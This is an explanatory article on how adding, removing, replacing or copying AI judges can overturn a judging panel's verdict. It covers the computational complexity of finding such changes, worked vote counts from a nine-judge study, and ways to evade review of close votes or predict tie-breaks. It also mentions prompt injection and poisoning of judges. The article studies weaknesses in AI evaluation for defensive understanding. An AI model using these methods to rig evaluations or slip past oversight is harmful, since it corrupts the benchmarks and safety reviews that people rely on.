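# Changing the verdict of a panel of AI judges by adding or removing judges, and how hard it is to compute

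## Panels of AI judges and the theory of election control

A panel of AI judges is a group of AI models that each grade the same work, together with a rule that combines their votes into one verdict. Developers use such panels to score benchmarks, compare models and grade answers during training. Someone who cannot change any votes may still be able to reverse a panel's verdict by adding, removing or replacing a judge, or by splitting the panel into groups. Election theorists call this control. Since the late 1980s they have studied, for many voting rules, whether control can succeed and how much computation it takes to find a change that works. Unlike the human voters they studied, an AI judge can be copied, because it is a model with a prompt and some settings, and anyone with access to it can run a second copy for very little money.

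### Judges and majority rules

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI judge as a function performed by a large language model (LLM). It takes one or more samples and an evaluation context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and sometimes worked examples, and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. In election terms, the judge is a voter, and the things it can vote for (pass or fail, answer A or answer B, one of several labels) are the candidates, or options.

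Using language models as judges gained ground in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Most evaluators then relied on one large model, typically OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected that a single large judge is expensive and tends to favour its own outputs. They proposed a "Panel of LLM evaluators" and built one from three smaller models, Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model graded alone, and a voting function pooled the grades. For right-or-wrong judgements, the panel used what the paper calls max voting, which apparently means choosing the label with more votes. For scores from 1 to 5, it used the average, because three judges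 often produced no clear majority.

The panel did better than GPT-4 on all three single-hop question-answering datasets tested, and it cost seven to eight times less to run. On Natural Questions, its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. But Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the panel on HotpotQA (0.873 against 0.867), and GPT-4's score on Natural Questions rose to 0.725 when its prompt included an instruction not to overthink. Verga and colleagues left "panel selection", the choice of which models to include, to future work.

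Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual theoretical reason to expect more from a panel than from one judge. If judges are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, but they disagree on 48% of items. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, shows that visible disagreement becomes nearly certain as the number of advisers grows, and that it approaches certainty faster than a correct majority does when each adviser's accuracy is below 80%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that real judges are far from independent, since they make the same mistakes on the same items. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) notes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the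 members' abilities are very unequal, but adds that one rarely knows in advance which member is strongest.

Even so, panels of AI judges are now common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a majority vote among judges from different model families, and treats a 3–0 verdict as high-confidence and a 2–1 verdict as medium-confidence. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's benchmark for reading Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, breaks each reference answer into small claims. Three judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vote on whether a response states each claim, and a claim counts as met when at least two vote yes. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues credit the 2024 proposal. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a jury of five grades answers for reinforcement learning and accepts an answer if at least three members do.

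These are strict majority rules, which require an option to get more than half the votes. When there are three or more options, many panels use plurality instead, so the option with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half. Taking the median score works much like a majority vote. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses the median of three judges' scores, which reaches any given pass mark exactly when at least two of the scores do. Some panels are stricter, such as the juries studied in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which accept a piece of code only when every judge agrees.

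Adding or removing a judge matters most when the vote is close, and close votes are common. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a committee of three judges was unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses. Shaik and colleagues left out one judge at a time to check how stable their measurement was. The remaining pair reached the full panel's verdict on 78 to 89% of claims, depending on the pair, and the researchers consider the three-judge verdict stable. Still, removing one judge affected 11 to 22% of the verdicts, even though no judge was chosen for removal in order to change a particular verdict.

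### The framework of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick

*How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987) examines what a person could achieve by picking judges deliberately. A journal published it in 1992, and later authors cite it by that year. In the paper, the chairman of an election has a favourite candidate and can fix some matter of procedure. On an AI panel, the chairman is whoever decides which models sit. "Adversary" is a plainer word for this person, though they may well be the panel's own organiser.

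The adversary is assumed to know the voting rule and every vote, including the votes that outsiders would cast if they joined. The voters are sincere, so no vote changes in response to the adversary's moves. Bartholdi and colleagues call these assumptions conservative, without claiming they are realistic, because if control is hard even for an adversary who knows everything, the difficulty does not come from missing information. Hardness under full information carries over to any natural model of partial information that has full information as a special case, but a problem that is easy for an all-knowing adversary may be hard for one who has to guess. Full information is a more realistic assumption for AI panels than for human electorates, because an adversary who can run a judge on the item at hand can see its vote before deciding whether to include it.

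An instance of control by adding voters has five parts:

- a set C of options;
- an option c in which the adversary has an interest;
- a list V with the votes of the registered panel;
- a list U with the votes of the pool, meaning the judges that could join but have not yet done so;
- a whole number k, the cap.

E(C, V) denotes the set of winners that the rule E selects. In constructive control by adding voters, the question is whether the pool contains a set U′ of at most k judges for which E(C, V ∪ U′) = {c}, making c the only winner. Control by deleting voters needs no pool, and the question is whether removing some set V′ of at most k judges from the panel gives E(C, V ∖ V′) = {c}. *Control in Computational Social Choice*, a survey by Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues for a 2025 conference, still states the adding problem in essentially this form.

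Suppose a panel of three has voted fail, fail, pass, and an adversary who wants the item to pass can add judges from a pool of four who would vote pass, pass, pass, fail. If the adversary can add up to two judges, adding two who would vote pass makes the item pass by 3 to 2. If the limit is one, the best result is a 2 to 2 tie. The convention in this literature is that pass must be the unique winner, so the adversary fails if there is a tie. Under a second convention, the nonunique-winner model, a tie would count as a success. Actual panels break ties somehow, and when there are two options, the tie-breaking method changes the number of extra judges the adversary needs by at most one. Bartholdi and colleagues leave tie-breaking out so that their results hold whichever method a real election uses.

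The same tie would satisfy an adversary who only wanted to prevent an outright fail verdict. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) introduced this second goal, called destructive control. The instance is the same, but the question is whether the adversary can ensure that a given option c is not the unique winner. Someone whose model is under safety review may only need to keep the panel from declaring it unsafe, even if the panel never declares it safe.

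The two goals are closely connected. If adding judges can ever make c the sole winner under some rule, then deleting judges can also take sole victory away from c under that rule, because the adversary can start from the enlarged panel and remove the added judges. The reverse also holds. This connection does not establish how hard such changes are to find. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also observed a connection in difficulty for rules that always produce at least one winner. To find out whether c can lose its sole victory under such a rule, the adversary can check, for each other option, whether some permitted change would make it win or tie for the win. With m options, this requires solving at most m − 1 constructive control problems with ties allowed. Destructive control under such a rule is therefore never substantially harder than constructive control with ties allowed.

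Bartholdi and colleagues also cover partitioning voters into two committees, and adding, deleting and partitioning candidates. Later work added control by replacement, in which a new judge replaces each one removed, so the panel stays the same size.

### Easy, hard and impossible

A successful change may exist without anybody being able to find it. The crudest method is to try every permitted selection. With a pool of ten judges and a cap of three, there are 175 selections, which a laptop can check instantly. With a pool of 40 and a cap of ten, there are about 850 million selections of exactly ten judges, before counting the smaller ones. With a pool of 80 and a cap of 20, there are about 3.5 billion billion selections of exactly 20.

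Complexity theory describes how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size n of the problem instance. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If a method takes n² steps, doubling n multiplies the number of steps by four. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps runs in exponential time, and doubling n squares the number of steps. By convention, polynomial-time methods are considered fast and exponential-time methods slow.

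NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Control is in NP under any voting rule whose winner is quick to compute, because one can check a proposed list of judges to add by adding them and counting again. P contains the questions in NP that a polynomial-time method can answer without being given a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast procedure can translate every other problem in NP into any one of them. A fast method for one would therefore give a fast method for all of NP, but computer scientists know of none. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as these but need not be in NP.

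Hitting Set is the NP-complete problem of deciding, given a collection of sets and a number K, whether some choice of at most K elements includes a member of every set. Bartholdi and colleagues give an example with nine triples drawn from the numbers 1 to 5 and K = 2, where the only solution is the pair 2 and 5. This example has only ten pairs to try, but no known method reliably avoids a similar search in large instances. To prove that a control problem is NP-hard, one shows how to turn any instance of a problem like Hitting Set into an election, in polynomial time, so that the adversary can succeed exactly when the original instance has a solution. An efficient method for the control problem could then be used to solve the original problem efficiently.

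With these tools Bartholdi and colleagues sort voting rules by how they stand up to each type of control:

- A rule is immune if control of that type never works, whatever the votes.
- A rule is vulnerable if control sometimes works and a polynomial-time method recognises when.
- A rule is resistant if control sometimes works but recognising when is NP-hard.

The original definition of vulnerability requires only a quick yes-or-no answer. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use "certifiably vulnerable" for cases in which the method also finds the change itself, with the fewest possible additions or deletions, which is what an adversary would want. In *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006) point out that immunity and vulnerability are both "easy" for a computer, but for opposite reasons. Under an immune rule, the answer is trivial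 because the adversary can change nothing. All three labels apply to a rule and a type of control, not to an individual panel. A panel may be safe under a vulnerable rule because the margin, the number of votes by which the leading option is ahead, is too large to overcome within the adversary's cap.

### Hardness as a shield

Interest in resistance grew out of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its successors, which established that voters can manipulate every reasonable election system by misreporting their preferences, so better design could not rule manipulation out. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that complexity "might protect the integrity of social choice" by making manipulation too laborious to work out. In their paper on control, they suggested that some rules might resist even a chairman with a large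 computer and perfect information, and noted that cryptographers had already based codes on the difficulty of NP-complete problems. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, described hardness results as "shields against attacks".

Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged the limits of computational hardness as a protection against control. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It implies that, unless P equals NP, every method will be slow on some sufficiently large instances, but it does not establish how often those instances occur. They would have preferred a guarantee about typical elections, but they had no account of what a typical election is. They also noted that any problem with a fixed limit on instance size is technically easy, because complete enumeration solves it.

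Both reservations matter more for AI panels than for electorates. Many current panels have three members, and an organiser who chooses them from a dozen models can check every combination. The argument made for small human committees, that a person with pencil and paper may find even a small instance too much work, does not apply to an adversary who can run language models. Computational hardness could offer some protection when the pool is large, and a pool of AI judges can grow quickly, since each new prompt or setting for the same model makes another judge.

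### Attacks that change the votes

Most research on the security of AI judges concerns attacks that change votes, whereas control leaves every vote as it is. Al Masoud and colleagues divide these attacks by timing. Training-time attacks corrupt the judge before anybody uses it, for example by poisoning its training data. Inference-time attacks work through what the judge reads, as in prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text under evaluation. Among the defences they review, committees of seven different models did best in one study, cutting the success rate of injection attacks to between 10 and 19%. A panel can therefore protect well against changed votes and still be open to control through its membership.

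Election theory distinguishes manipulation from bribery. In manipulation, a given group of voters choose their own ballots to get the result they want. In bribery, an outsider picks up to k voters and rewrites their ballots. Poisoning a judge or attacking it with prompt injection resembles bribery. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) studies manipulation by testing whether language models acting as voters can spot when misreporting their preferences would benefit them.

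The distinction between bribery and control is less clear for AI judges than these definitions suggest. If someone edits the rubric in a sitting judge's prompt and its vote changes, that is bribery. If they instead remove the judge and add the same model with the edited rubric, that is formally a replacement and no judge's vote has changed, but the effect on the tally is the same. Bartholdi and colleagues distinguished control from strategic voting by assuming that added votes come from a "fixed known set", whereas a strategic voter may profess any preference. That assumption may not hold when an adversary can write a prompt for each new judge.

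### Four kinds of supply

How far the classical results apply to an AI panel therefore depends on where the extra judges come from. Two judges are of the same type if they cast the same vote on the item being judged. Suppose the pool contains aᵢ judges of type i, and the adversary adds xᵢ of them to the panel.

| Supply | Votes on offer | Judges of each type | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool with a cap | those in the pool | xᵢ ≤ aᵢ | at most k |
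| Copying with a cap | those in the pool | any xᵢ | at most k |
| Copying without a cap | those in the pool | any xᵢ | no limit |
| Made-to-order judges | every vote the rule allows | any xᵢ | at most k, or no limit |

The fixed pool with a cap is the 1992 framework unchanged. It fits an organiser who keeps a list of approved models and uses each at most once. Copying means adding the same judge any number of times, with the simplifying assumption that each copy votes as the original does. Copying is cheap. Verga and colleagues put the cost of their whole panel at $1.25 per million input tokens in 2024, so all three judges could read a thousand-token answer for about an eighth of a cent. A budget or a limit on the size of the panel may still cap the number of copies. Copying without a cap models a system that admits any number of judges.

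A made-to-order judge has been prompted or trained by the adversary to cast a particular vote. Adding k such judges lets the adversary choose k new ballots freely, which is the manipulation problem with k manipulators. Replacing k existing judges with them is equivalent to bribing k voters. Experiments are needed to establish how reliably prompting or training can produce an arbitrary vote, and a full ranking of many answers is presumably harder to induce than a simple pass verdict.

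Neither copying judges nor making them to order can make an immune rule controllable. A pool in the classical framework may already contain any number of voters with identical preferences, so every panel produced in these ways also arises from some fixed pool, and immunity covers all such pools. These methods could still change whether a rule is vulnerable or resistant, in either direction. They give the adversary more combinations to search, but they also remove the scarcity that can make a search hard, as when the pool holds only one judge who votes the way the adversary needs.

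Copying also affects how one measures the size of an instance. The standard convention lists ballots one at a time because people cast one ballot each, as Faliszewski and colleagues remark in their 2006 survey. A pool of copyable judges can be described much more briefly, with one line per type, and a cap of a million judges takes only seven digits. A method that seats judges one by one needs up to a million steps for that cap, and ten times as many for each further digit. Its running time is polynomial in the length of a list of ballots but exponential in the number of digits in the cap, so a proof of vulnerability under the standard convention does not automatically carry over to copying.

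## A nine-judge panel that picks the label with the most votes

Plurality voting is the simplest rule for testing whether copying judges makes control harder or easier. Kohli ran a plurality panel of nine models and published enough detail to work out how close each vote was.

### Nine models and three labels

The panel consisted of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, and one model each from five other developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each item was a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A judge answered "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The main experiment used 1,000 pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.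 All nine judges received the same prompt and ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable. The label with the most votes became the verdict.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7%, 91.2% to 88.7% and 95.5% to 92.7%. Without the correct answers, an organiser could not have known which judge was best. Some panels do better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed each of its members.

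### Two effective votes

Nine judges add little to one if they make the same mistakes. For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if one judge's errors give no indication of the other's. The average, written φ̄, was 0.391. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts this figure into an effective number of votes for a panel of k judges:

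n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of k judges with average correlation φ̄ has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ̄)/k, and that of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. Kohli's panel has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 on average, and a panel of any size with the same average correlation would stay below 1/0.391, about 2.6.

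Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different developers helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from two different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are equivalent to about 5.8 independent ones.

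Other panels give similar results. The judges in SynthAVE had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 configurations amount to about 2.6 effective votes. The developer mattered more there, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third in a pool of 13 judges, which limits the effective number to about 2.0 and 1.4. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models gave only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the three ChaosNLI tasks. When they compared the panel's spread of votes with the spread of human labels, instead of scoring each vote as right or wrong, the same judges were worth between 2.3 and 6.5 human labels, depending on the task and the method.

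The Kish formula measures how much information the votes carry, but plurality counts every vote in full. An adversary who wants to overturn nine votes therefore has to outnumber all nine, even when their effective number is two.

### Finding the smallest change

Let s(d) be the number of votes for option d, and let c be the option the adversary wants as sole winner. Suppose c is not already the sole winner and the pool holds enough judges who vote for c. The smallest changes that make c the sole winner are as follows.

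- Adding takes s(d) − s(c) + 1 judges who vote for c, where d is the rival with the most votes.
- Deleting takes the sum, over all rivals d, of max(0, s(d) − s(c) + 1).
- Replacing takes the smallest k for which the sum, over all rivals d, of max(0, s(d) − s(c) − k + 1) is at most k.

The formula for adding judges is correct because each new vote for c closes the gap to every rival by exactly one, while a new vote for a rival never helps c. The adversary therefore adds only votes for c, and adding fewer votes than the formula gives would leave the strongest rival tied or ahead.

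When deleting judges, the adversary should never remove a vote for c, since that widens every gap. Each rival must end up with at most s(c) − 1 votes. Removing one judge lowers only one rival's total, so the number of deletions needed is the sum of those needed for each rival. If no judge voted for c, deleting judges can never make c win.

Replacement combines removal and addition. Loreggia and colleagues introduced it in 2015, according to *Insight into Voting Problem Complexity Using Randomized Classes* (2022). With k replacements, the best plan is to remove k votes for rivals and add k votes for c, which brings c to s(c) + k. The sum in the formula is the number of removals needed to push every rival below that total, so the plan succeeds if the sum is at most k. As k grows, the sum shrinks and the number of available removals rises, so the adversary can try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping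 at the first success.

If the pool contains too few votes for c, replacing judges can still make c win when there are three or more options. Suppose the votes are 5 for a, 4 for c and none for b, and every judge in the pool votes for b. Replacing two of a's supporters leaves 3 votes for a, 4 for c and 2 for b, so c wins without gaining a vote. The adversary can also check for such plans quickly, by counting how many votes each rival can take without reaching c's total.

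Bartholdi and colleagues proved that plurality is vulnerable to adding and deleting voters. They explained that each voter gives one vote to one candidate, no matter who else votes, so the adversary only has to count "good" and "bad" voters.

Suppose the panel has voted 6 to 3 for fail, and an adversary wants a pass. The adversary would have to add 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 judges who vote pass, making the vote 7 to 6 for pass, or delete four who voted fail, making it 3 to 2. Replacing only two judges is enough, because each replacement removes a fail vote and adds a pass vote, so the panel votes 5 to 4 for pass. With one replacement, it would still vote 5 to 4 for fail.

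If the adversary only wants to prevent a clear fail, three additions or three deletions produce a tie. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a method for doing this with any number of options. To stop a label c from winning alone by adding judges, the adversary picks the closest rival with enough supporters in the pool to catch up, since the closest rival overall may have no supporters left to add. To do the same by deleting judges, the adversary removes c's supporters until the nearest rival draws level, which works if some rival has at least one vote.

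### Requiring more than two thirds

Many organisers would respond by requiring a larger majority. Suppose an item passes only if more than two thirds of the judges vote pass, meaning more than twice as many passes as fails. With 6 fails, the item needs at least 13 passes. It has 3, so the adversary has to add ten judges instead of four. Adding nine would give 12 passes out of 18, which is exactly two thirds, not more.

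The higher threshold gives less protection against deleting or replacing judges. Each fail that the adversary removes lowers the number of passes required by two, so deleting five fails is enough, leaving 3 passes and 1 fail. Replacing four fails with passes also works, and gives 7 passes and 2 fails. If an organiser fixes the number of seats but lets somebody else fill them, the higher threshold raises the number of judges the adversary must replace from two to four.

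The higher threshold also makes it easier to block a pass. A panel that votes 7 to 2 in favour passes the item under either rule. Under simple majority, an adversary must add five fails to tie the vote. Under the two-thirds rule, the adversary can block the pass by adding two fails, since 7 is not more than twice 4, or by replacing one pass with a fail. If the rule requires unanimity, one added fail blocks any pass. Whether a supermajority protects a panel therefore depends on which error the organiser fears. For a safety review that must not approve a dangerous model, making a pass harder to force may be worth making it easier to block.

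### Copying removes the limit on supply

In the classical problem, the adversary can run out of suitable judges to add. If the pool for the 6–3 panel contains only three judges who vote pass, the adversary cannot add the four passes needed, however high the cap. An adversary who can copy judges needs only one that votes pass and can add it four times. With copying, control by adding is possible exactly when some available judge votes for c and the cap is larger than the leader's margin over c.

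The computation stays easy even when the instance describes judges by type and writes the numbers in digits. Adding takes one subtraction and one comparison, which take hardly longer for a million judges than for ten. Deleting takes a short sum. For replacing, the adversary can repeatedly test the middle of the range of k and discard half, because if some k works, every larger feasible k works too. With a cap of a million, this takes about 20 tests, while trying each k in turn could take too long. Plurality therefore remains vulnerable to control when judges can be copied, and the adversary is no longer limited by how many suitable judges exist.

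Only the margin then protects the verdict, and only if there is a cap on how many judges can be added or replaced. If any number can be added, they can overturn any margin. Fixing the number of seats does not help much on its own, because five replacements can reverse any vote of nine judges, including a unanimous one.

Real copies of a judge may not vote identically, but for some models they come close. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries made of one repeated model on LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which of two answers follows the instructions. It found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. If a judge's votes vary between runs, the adversary may have to add a few spare copies. With a correlation of 0.95, even an unlimited number of copies would be worth only about 1.05 effective votes under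 the Kish formula. Plurality still gives every copy a full vote, so an adversary can gain as many votes as they like while adding almost no information.

### How many verdicts a few judges can change

Kohli's appendix sorts the 1,000 items by how much the judges disagreed, measured as entropy. Each entropy value on the list matches exactly one way of dividing nine votes among three labels, so we can work out how often each division occurred. The last three columns of the table, calculated with the formulas above, give the number of judges an adversary would have to add, delete or replace to make the runner-up the sole winner. When labels tie for the lead, one of them counts as the runner-up.

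| Votes | Items | Verdict correct | Add | Delete | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 10 | impossible | 5 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 7–1–1 | 27 | 74.1% | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 6–2–1 | 32 | 46.9% | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5–2–2 | 7 | 57.1% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5–3–1 | 22 | 45.5% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
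| 4–3–2 | 12 | 50.0% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4–4–1 | 7 | 57.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–3–3 | 4 | not reported | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding one judge can change the verdict on 1.1% of items, adding two on 13.9%, three on 16.1% and four on 31.2%. The share rises unevenly because most votes split between two labels, and with nine votes the margin is then always odd. Replacing judges is much more effective. Replacing one can change the verdict on 13.9% of items, two on 31.2% and three on 47.6%.

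An adversary who only needs a tie needs one fewer added judge, so one added judge can affect 13.9% of items, two can affect 16.1%, and three can affect 31.2%. The verdict then depends on how the panel breaks ties. Kohli used a hash function, which turns the item's number and the sequence of votes into an apparently random but repeatable choice. This suits a research study, but on a panel under attack, an adversary who knew the function could compute its choice in advance and might try the new vote at different places in the sequence until the tie broke in their favor.

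On 681 of the 1,000 items, at least one of the nine judges disagreed with the leading label, and an adversary could overturn any of these verdicts by adding eight copies of a dissenting judge. Copying panel members cannot change the 319 unanimous verdicts, but an adversary could still overturn them by finding or prompting a judge that votes differently.

These shares are computed for each item separately, for an adversary who would be satisfied with the runner-up. In a benchmark, the same judges usually grade every item, so a judge added for its vote on one item also votes on all the others. The effect on a total score can then be small. When Kohli removed the judges one at a time, the panel's accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points.

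Six of those nine removals made the panel more accurate, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most. An organiser may therefore have an honest reason to remove a judge, but a dishonest organiser could give the same reason. The same is true of replacing judges. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they tested, some replacement raised accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and also made the panel's errors more diverse. The judges they added ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, and those they removed ranked between 1st and 6th. Seeing a panel swap two of its best judges for weaker ones is therefore not enough to tell whether the organiser wanted a better panel or a different verdict.

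Li and colleagues also evaluated every possible panel of seven, 3,365,856 for each dataset. Once each model has voted on each item, checking another panel only requires counting votes. An adversary with a pool of 32 judges could search all panels of this size in the same way, even under a voting rule with no shortcut like the ones above.

### What shared errors do to margins

Correlated errors make votes more lopsided. If Kohli's nine judges had the same individual accuracies but made their errors independently, all nine would be right on about 29 of the 1,000 items. They were all right on 290. They were also all wrong on 51, while Kohli's independence model predicts fewer than one such item. Both kinds of agreement produce large margins, and the larger the margin, the more judges must be added or removed to overturn the verdict, whether it is right or wrong.

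All nine judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items, which make up 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts. Kohli estimates that independent judges would be unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. On the other 22 of the 51, the judges split their votes between the two wrong labels. Since none of the nine judges voted for the correct label on any of the 51 items, no panel made by selecting or copying them can produce it. To correct these verdicts by changing the panel, an organiser would need to add a judge that makes different mistakes.

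It may be difficult to find a judge that doesn't share the panel's mistakes, even among judges of another design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 high-confidence errors made by a decision model, an alternative to a general language model as judge. Three language models judging the same items repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with the paper's expected number of about 121.

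Small panels have the same problem. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models factual claims, some containing a deliberate error. When the error was a wrong number, the judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the false claims, 3.13 times as many as independent errors would produce. When it was a wrong name, they unanimously accepted only 3.1%, but this was 18.13 times the expected rate. Both figures exclude claims whose errors GPT-4o had failed to detect, so impossible questions alone don't explain the shared errors. When given a trusted reference text, the same judges never unanimously accepted a false claim from either group. However, in a test on scientific claims, their errors remained somewhat correlated even with references.

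Many organisers send split votes to a human reviewer and trust unanimous ones. Zhou and Lin point out that this practice cannot catch a unanimous error. It does offer some protection against control, since an adversary who makes the smallest change needed to flip the verdict usually ends up with a close vote. Replacing two judges turns the 6–3 vote for fail into a 5–4 vote for pass, which a reviewer would see. To avoid review, the adversary has to replace all six judges who voted fail with judges who vote pass.

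The closest verdicts in the table take the fewest added or removed judges to change, and they are also the least reliable. The panel was right on only 46.6% of its 5–4 votes, so accuracy might not fall much if an adversary overturned all of them. An adversary with an interest in the outcome would instead overturn only the verdicts where the change helps them, such as those that failed their own model's answers.

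Making a panel more accurate can thus make it easier to control. Consider nine judges choosing between two options, each right 67.5% of the time, about the average in Kohli's panel. If they always vote alike, every vote is 9–0 and takes ten added judges to overturn, but the panel is right only 67.5% of the time. If they vote independently, the panel is right about 87% of the time, but about 29% of its votes are 5–4 and two added judges can overturn them. More varied judges would improve many current panels, but would probably also make a cap on added judges more necessary.

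### Two parties who each strike judges

So far a single adversary has chosen the changes. If two parties with opposite interests can each remove the same number of judges, their changes largely cancel out. Suppose each party removes three judges from the panel that voted 6–3 for a fail. The party that wants a fail removes the three judges who voted pass, and the party that wants a pass removes three who voted fail. The verdict is still a fail, now by 3 to 0. The margin is still three votes, but a careful reader of the tally would think the panel had been unanimous.

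*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) studies how two opposed parties can choose a small group that represents a larger one, with juries as a leading example. It assumes that both parties can rank everyone in the pool from most to least favourable to one side. In the paper's Quantile mechanism, one party divides the pool into sets of fixed sizes and the other picks one member from each. To choose three judges from nine, the party that wants a pass makes one set of two and two sets of three, and leaves one judge out. Its best plan is to put the two most lenient judges in the small set, the next three in another and the next three in the last. The opponent then picks the strictest judge from each set. This selects the 2nd, 5th and 8th most lenient judges, and the same three would be chosen if the parties exchanged roles.

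For the 6–3 pool, these three judges vote pass, fail, fail, so the small panel has the same proportions as the pool. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other procedure yields a more representative panel by any of three standard measures of distance between distributions. When the pool and the small panel both have an odd number of members, as here, the small panel always includes the pool's median judge. So on a question with two options, its majority verdict matches the whole pool's, and neither party can change it by how they divide or pick.

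The guarantee depends on the pool. If one party can add four copies of a lenient judge to the nine before the selection begins, the pool votes 7 to 6 for a pass, and even a perfectly representative procedure will reproduce that majority. The guarantee also requires an opponent who can strike judges, which a developer choosing the judges for its own benchmark doesn't have.

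## Comparing two models when judges can be swapped or sampled again

Many evaluations compare two AI systems by having a judge read a prompt and each system's answer, then pick the better answer. Repeating this over hundreds of prompts gives each system a win rate. To bias the comparison, an adversary needs a judge that favors the same system on most prompts.

### Judges that favour their own family

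Such a judge might come from the favoured system's own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied answers and a judge, but no judge graded its own answers. The experiment produced 9,312 judgments from 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two presentation orders and four judges. They counted a comparison as a tie if the judge picked different winners in the two orders.

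To separate favouritism from answer quality, we can compare a judge's support for its own family's answers with the other judges' support for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its average support for the other families, 46.0%, gives a gap of 16 points, but part of that gap arises because Qwen wrote the strongest answers. The same comparison made the Yi judge seem unbiased, because Yi's answers were the weakest. Measured against the other judges, Yi favoured its own family by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4. The average across the four judges was 6.7 points.

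Differences in quality don't seem to explain this preference. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human verdicts on the same answers, the estimated preference hardly changed. Familiarity may explain more of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The researchers claim only a correlation between familiarity and the preference.

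The baseline was a balanced panel of four judges, one from each family. Using a panel in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two systems changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of them. Panels of only Qwen judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 22.1% of comparisons, and panels of only Gemma judges disagreed with it on 58.3%.

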